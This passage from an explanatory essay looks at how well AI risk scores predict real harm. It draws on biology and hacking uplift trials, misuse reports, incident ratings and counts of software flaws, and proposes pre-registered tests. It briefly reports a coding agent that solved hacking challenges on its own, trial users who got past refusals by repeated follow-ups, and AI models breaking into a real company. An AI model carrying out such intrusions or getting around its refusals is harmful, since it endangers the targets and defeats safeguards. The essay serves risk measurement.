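SaferAI and GovAI rely on similar judgements to convert capability into a chance of success, so this is an unusually direct check on that step. The forecasts were much too high. A forecast of 27% implies that about 21 people in the AI group would finish, but only four did.

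The forecasts of uplift are harder to judge. The median forecasts for all respondents imply that AI would multiply success by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. The virologists were furthest off on both success rates, but their medians imply a multiple of 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about how many people will succeed and still be roughly right about how much AI helps, but expected harm depends on both.

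The result changed forecasts only a little. Among those who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They seem to have thought that much of this risk depends on things other than what novices can do in a laboratory.

Trials like this are slow but not especially expensive. METR (2026) puts the cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. But four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release.

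### Trials of hacking

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. They asked 157 people to attempt three complete attacks, and let half of them use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most effects were too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills.

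That result was out of date before it was published in May. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas participants in the earlier trial had eight hours and a chatbot. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the human supervisor did little more than deal with stalled processes.

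A model's own test score may therefore be a poor guide to how much the model helps someone who asks it for advice, but a much better guide when the user hands it the whole task. Anyone who draws a mapping curve needs to state which kind of user it describes. A curve based on the 2025 trial would have shown almost no uplift on the harder attacks just as anyone able to install the tool became able to carry them out.

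The trials also differ in how they treated safeguards. In the hacking trial, half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The hacking trial therefore tests a score that includes safeguards, while the laboratory trial is closer to a test of capability alone.

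Contests provide more data but weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a 72-hour competition in which 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 teams without them. The teams chose whether to use AI, so the AI teams may already have been more skilled.

### From practice networks to real ones

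An AI that can break into a practice network may not be able to break into a defended one. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that its simulated networks are "easier targets" than real ones and lack some security features. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* adds that real attackers face live defenders and more complex systems. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack, though such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

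In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which shows that the hacking skill measured by benchmarks can carry over to real attacks. Epoch AI argues that the models' ability to do this wasn't surprising, because several benchmarks had already shown that frontier models could find flaws in real software and write attacks that exploit them. But Epoch AI made this argument after the incident. A real test would need a prediction made beforehand and a count of the times similar models could have broken into a network and didn't.

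### Reports of misuse and incidents

Even a perfect trial can't show how many criminals will use a model or how much damage they will do. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued that a cyber risk assessment has to cover both. Companies' reports of misuse offer some evidence about how criminals use AI.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), writing for Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts that the company had linked to misuse. They sorted the users' activities with MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue SaferAI uses for the steps of the attacks it models. The results led them to question whether an attacker's technical sophistication or number of techniques shows how dangerous the attacker is. This matters for SaferAI's models, which sort attackers by capability and resources.

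This kind of data could also show whether criminals ask for help with the steps where SaferAI expects AI to help most. It can't be used to measure total misuse, because it covers only the accounts that one company caught and leaves out criminals who use another company's model or run an open-weight model on their own computers. It's also a poor measure of damage, since the company may have closed an account before the attack succeeded.

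Incident databases cover many developers, but raters often disagree about how serious an incident was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts each rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect. Several language models' ratings matched the experts' final consensus at least as closely as the experts' ratings had matched each other, though the experts' low agreement makes that standard easy to meet.

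Such noisy ratings would make any risk score look worse than it is. If we treat 0.31 as the reliability of one expert's ratings, a score that tracked true severity perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.56 with them. Averaging the ratings of five such experts would raise the correlation to about 0.83. Where victims report their losses, measuring harm in dollars would avoid some of the disagreement.

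### The 2026 record on software flaws

The record of software flaws is far larger. Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported that the count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. It also reported that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

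The increase supports the claim that AI has become good at finding flaws. It is weaker evidence about attackers, because many of the people who look for flaws want to fix them. A score that predicted a surge in discoveries would have passed this test without being shown to predict harm.

The steady share is consistent with a doubling in the number of flaws that attackers use. For 2026, 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 for 2025 if the same share applied. The 2026 figure may still grow, since attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in the autumn.

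Neither number measures how many attacks occurred or how much damage they did. A flaw that attackers used once counts as much as one they used against ten thousand companies. Suppose attackers used 700 flaws one year, each in 100 successful attacks, and 1,400 flaws the next year, each in 40. If each attack caused $50,000 in damage, the number of exploited flaws would double, but total damage would fall from $3.5 billion to $2.8 billion. Analysts need records of losses to test a prediction about damage.

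### Why a good score can look bad, and a bad one good

Better records wouldn't solve every problem, because developers may respond to a high score by preventing the harm it predicts. In the invented attack, expected harm without safeguards is $6.0 million a year for Model B and $4.57 million for Model A. Suppose Model B's developer responds to its score by adding safeguards that stop 80% of attackers from getting any useful help, while Model A's developer adds none. Harm with Model B then falls to $2.0 million, less than half the harm with Model A. The scores would seem to have ranked the models in the wrong order, even though both forecasts of harm without safeguards were correct.

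Developers can deal with this by recording a second forecast that includes the safeguards they plan to use. The forecast without safeguards is easier to test on open-weight models because attackers can remove their safeguards.

Uneven reporting can also reverse a ranking. If 100 criminals use each model, and Model A's developer catches 60 of them while Model B's catches 20, Model A will appear to attract three times as much misuse. A regulator relying on those reports would penalise the developer with better monitoring.

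It is often hard to tell whether attackers used AI, and harder to tell whether it made a difference. With Model B, the invented attackers succeed 120 times a year, compared with 20 times without AI. If investigators find signs of AI in a tenth of the successful attacks, they will record 12 cases, far below the true increase of 100. If they find signs in all of them, they will record 120, which is too high because 20 would have succeeded anyway. Comparing total losses before and after a model's release avoids classifying each attack, but other changes in crime then affect the result.

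If companies use an AI model to find and fix their own flaws, losses may fall even though the same model makes each attacker more capable. A forecast of total damage would then be wrong, even though a forecast of attackers' success against a fixed set of defences would still be right. Researchers can measure that success separately by running decoy systems whose defences stay the same and recording how often attackers get in.

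A bad risk score can correlate with real harm because AI capability and many kinds of cybercrime may both increase over time. Any number that rises every year, even a model's release date, will correlate with losses that rise every year. With only a few years of data, a high correlation is almost no evidence that the score measures danger.

Scores built from incident records need to be tested against different incidents. CORTEX draws partly on the frequency of past incidents, so agreement with those incidents would show only that the score reflects its inputs. Later incidents would be a better test, but records of them may have the same biases. If journalists write more about chatbots than about industrial software, a score based on their past coverage will predict their future coverage, even if chatbots don't cause more harm.

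### A test that could start now

A workable test starts before a model's release. The publisher fixes the version of the score and gives its predictions to an outside organisation, along with the data source, the closing date and the results that would count against each prediction. Predictions should cover several outcomes, from a trial of a single step to recorded losses. For Model B, with the invented attackers who need help with every step, they might be:

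| Outcome | Expected without AI | Predicted with Model B | Results that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes when 100 novices try to raise privileges | 20 | 44 | Fewer than 34 or more than 54 |
| Successes when 100 novices try the whole attack | 2 | 12 | Fewer than 6 or more than 19 |
| Yearly claims to an insurer that covers a tenth of the targets | 2 | 12 | Fewer than 6 or more than 19 |

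If a prediction is right and the attempts are independent, the result will fall inside these limits at least 95% of the time. A real forecast would also have to account for uncertainty about the success rate, which would widen the limits. If the limits are so wide that almost any result fits, the prediction isn't useful.

Testing several outcomes helps to locate an error. If both trials match the predictions but the insurer receives only three claims, the error is probably in the estimates of the number of attackers, the safeguards or the defences. If the first trial doesn't match its prediction, the curve relating test score to success is wrong, and an accurate forecast of claims would be partly luck.

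Testing whether a model adds risk takes far fewer people than testing which of two models adds more. A trial needs roughly 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the predicted difference between Model B and no AI on the whole attack. Distinguishing Model B's predicted success rate of 12.0% from Model A's 9.1% would take about 1,800 per group. But about 85 per group would be enough to distinguish their predicted success rates at raising privileges, which are 44% and 24%. Trials that compare models should therefore concentrate on the steps where the score predicts the largest gaps.

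Some suitable predictions are already on record. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a 2026 repeat of the laboratory trial to find that 7% of people with AI complete the core tasks, rising to 11% in 2030. They also estimated how outbreak risk would change if a repeat found more uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* estimates the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI. Waiting for an epidemic would hardly test these estimates, because the chance of a decade without one is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher. New trials could test the forecasts of laboratory success much sooner.

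A score also has to predict better than simpler alternatives, such as the model's release date, its position on a general capability index, or the assumption that losses will keep growing at last year's rate. Each alternative needs its own recorded predictions, based on the same earlier models. Cases where the predictions differ are the most informative. Suppose Models A and B came out in the same month and have the same position on the general index. Release date and the index would both predict equal success at raising privileges, while the detailed score predicts a gap of 20 percentage points.

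SaferAI's nine scenarios allow a similar comparison between types of crime. Its models predicted the largest increase for phishing attacks that alter invoices, and decreases for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. An AI model's release date gives no reason to expect one type of crime to grow faster than another. Testing SaferAI's predictions would require consistently collected loss figures for all nine types. The two types with predicted decreases would have the two lowest growth rates by chance only one time in 36.
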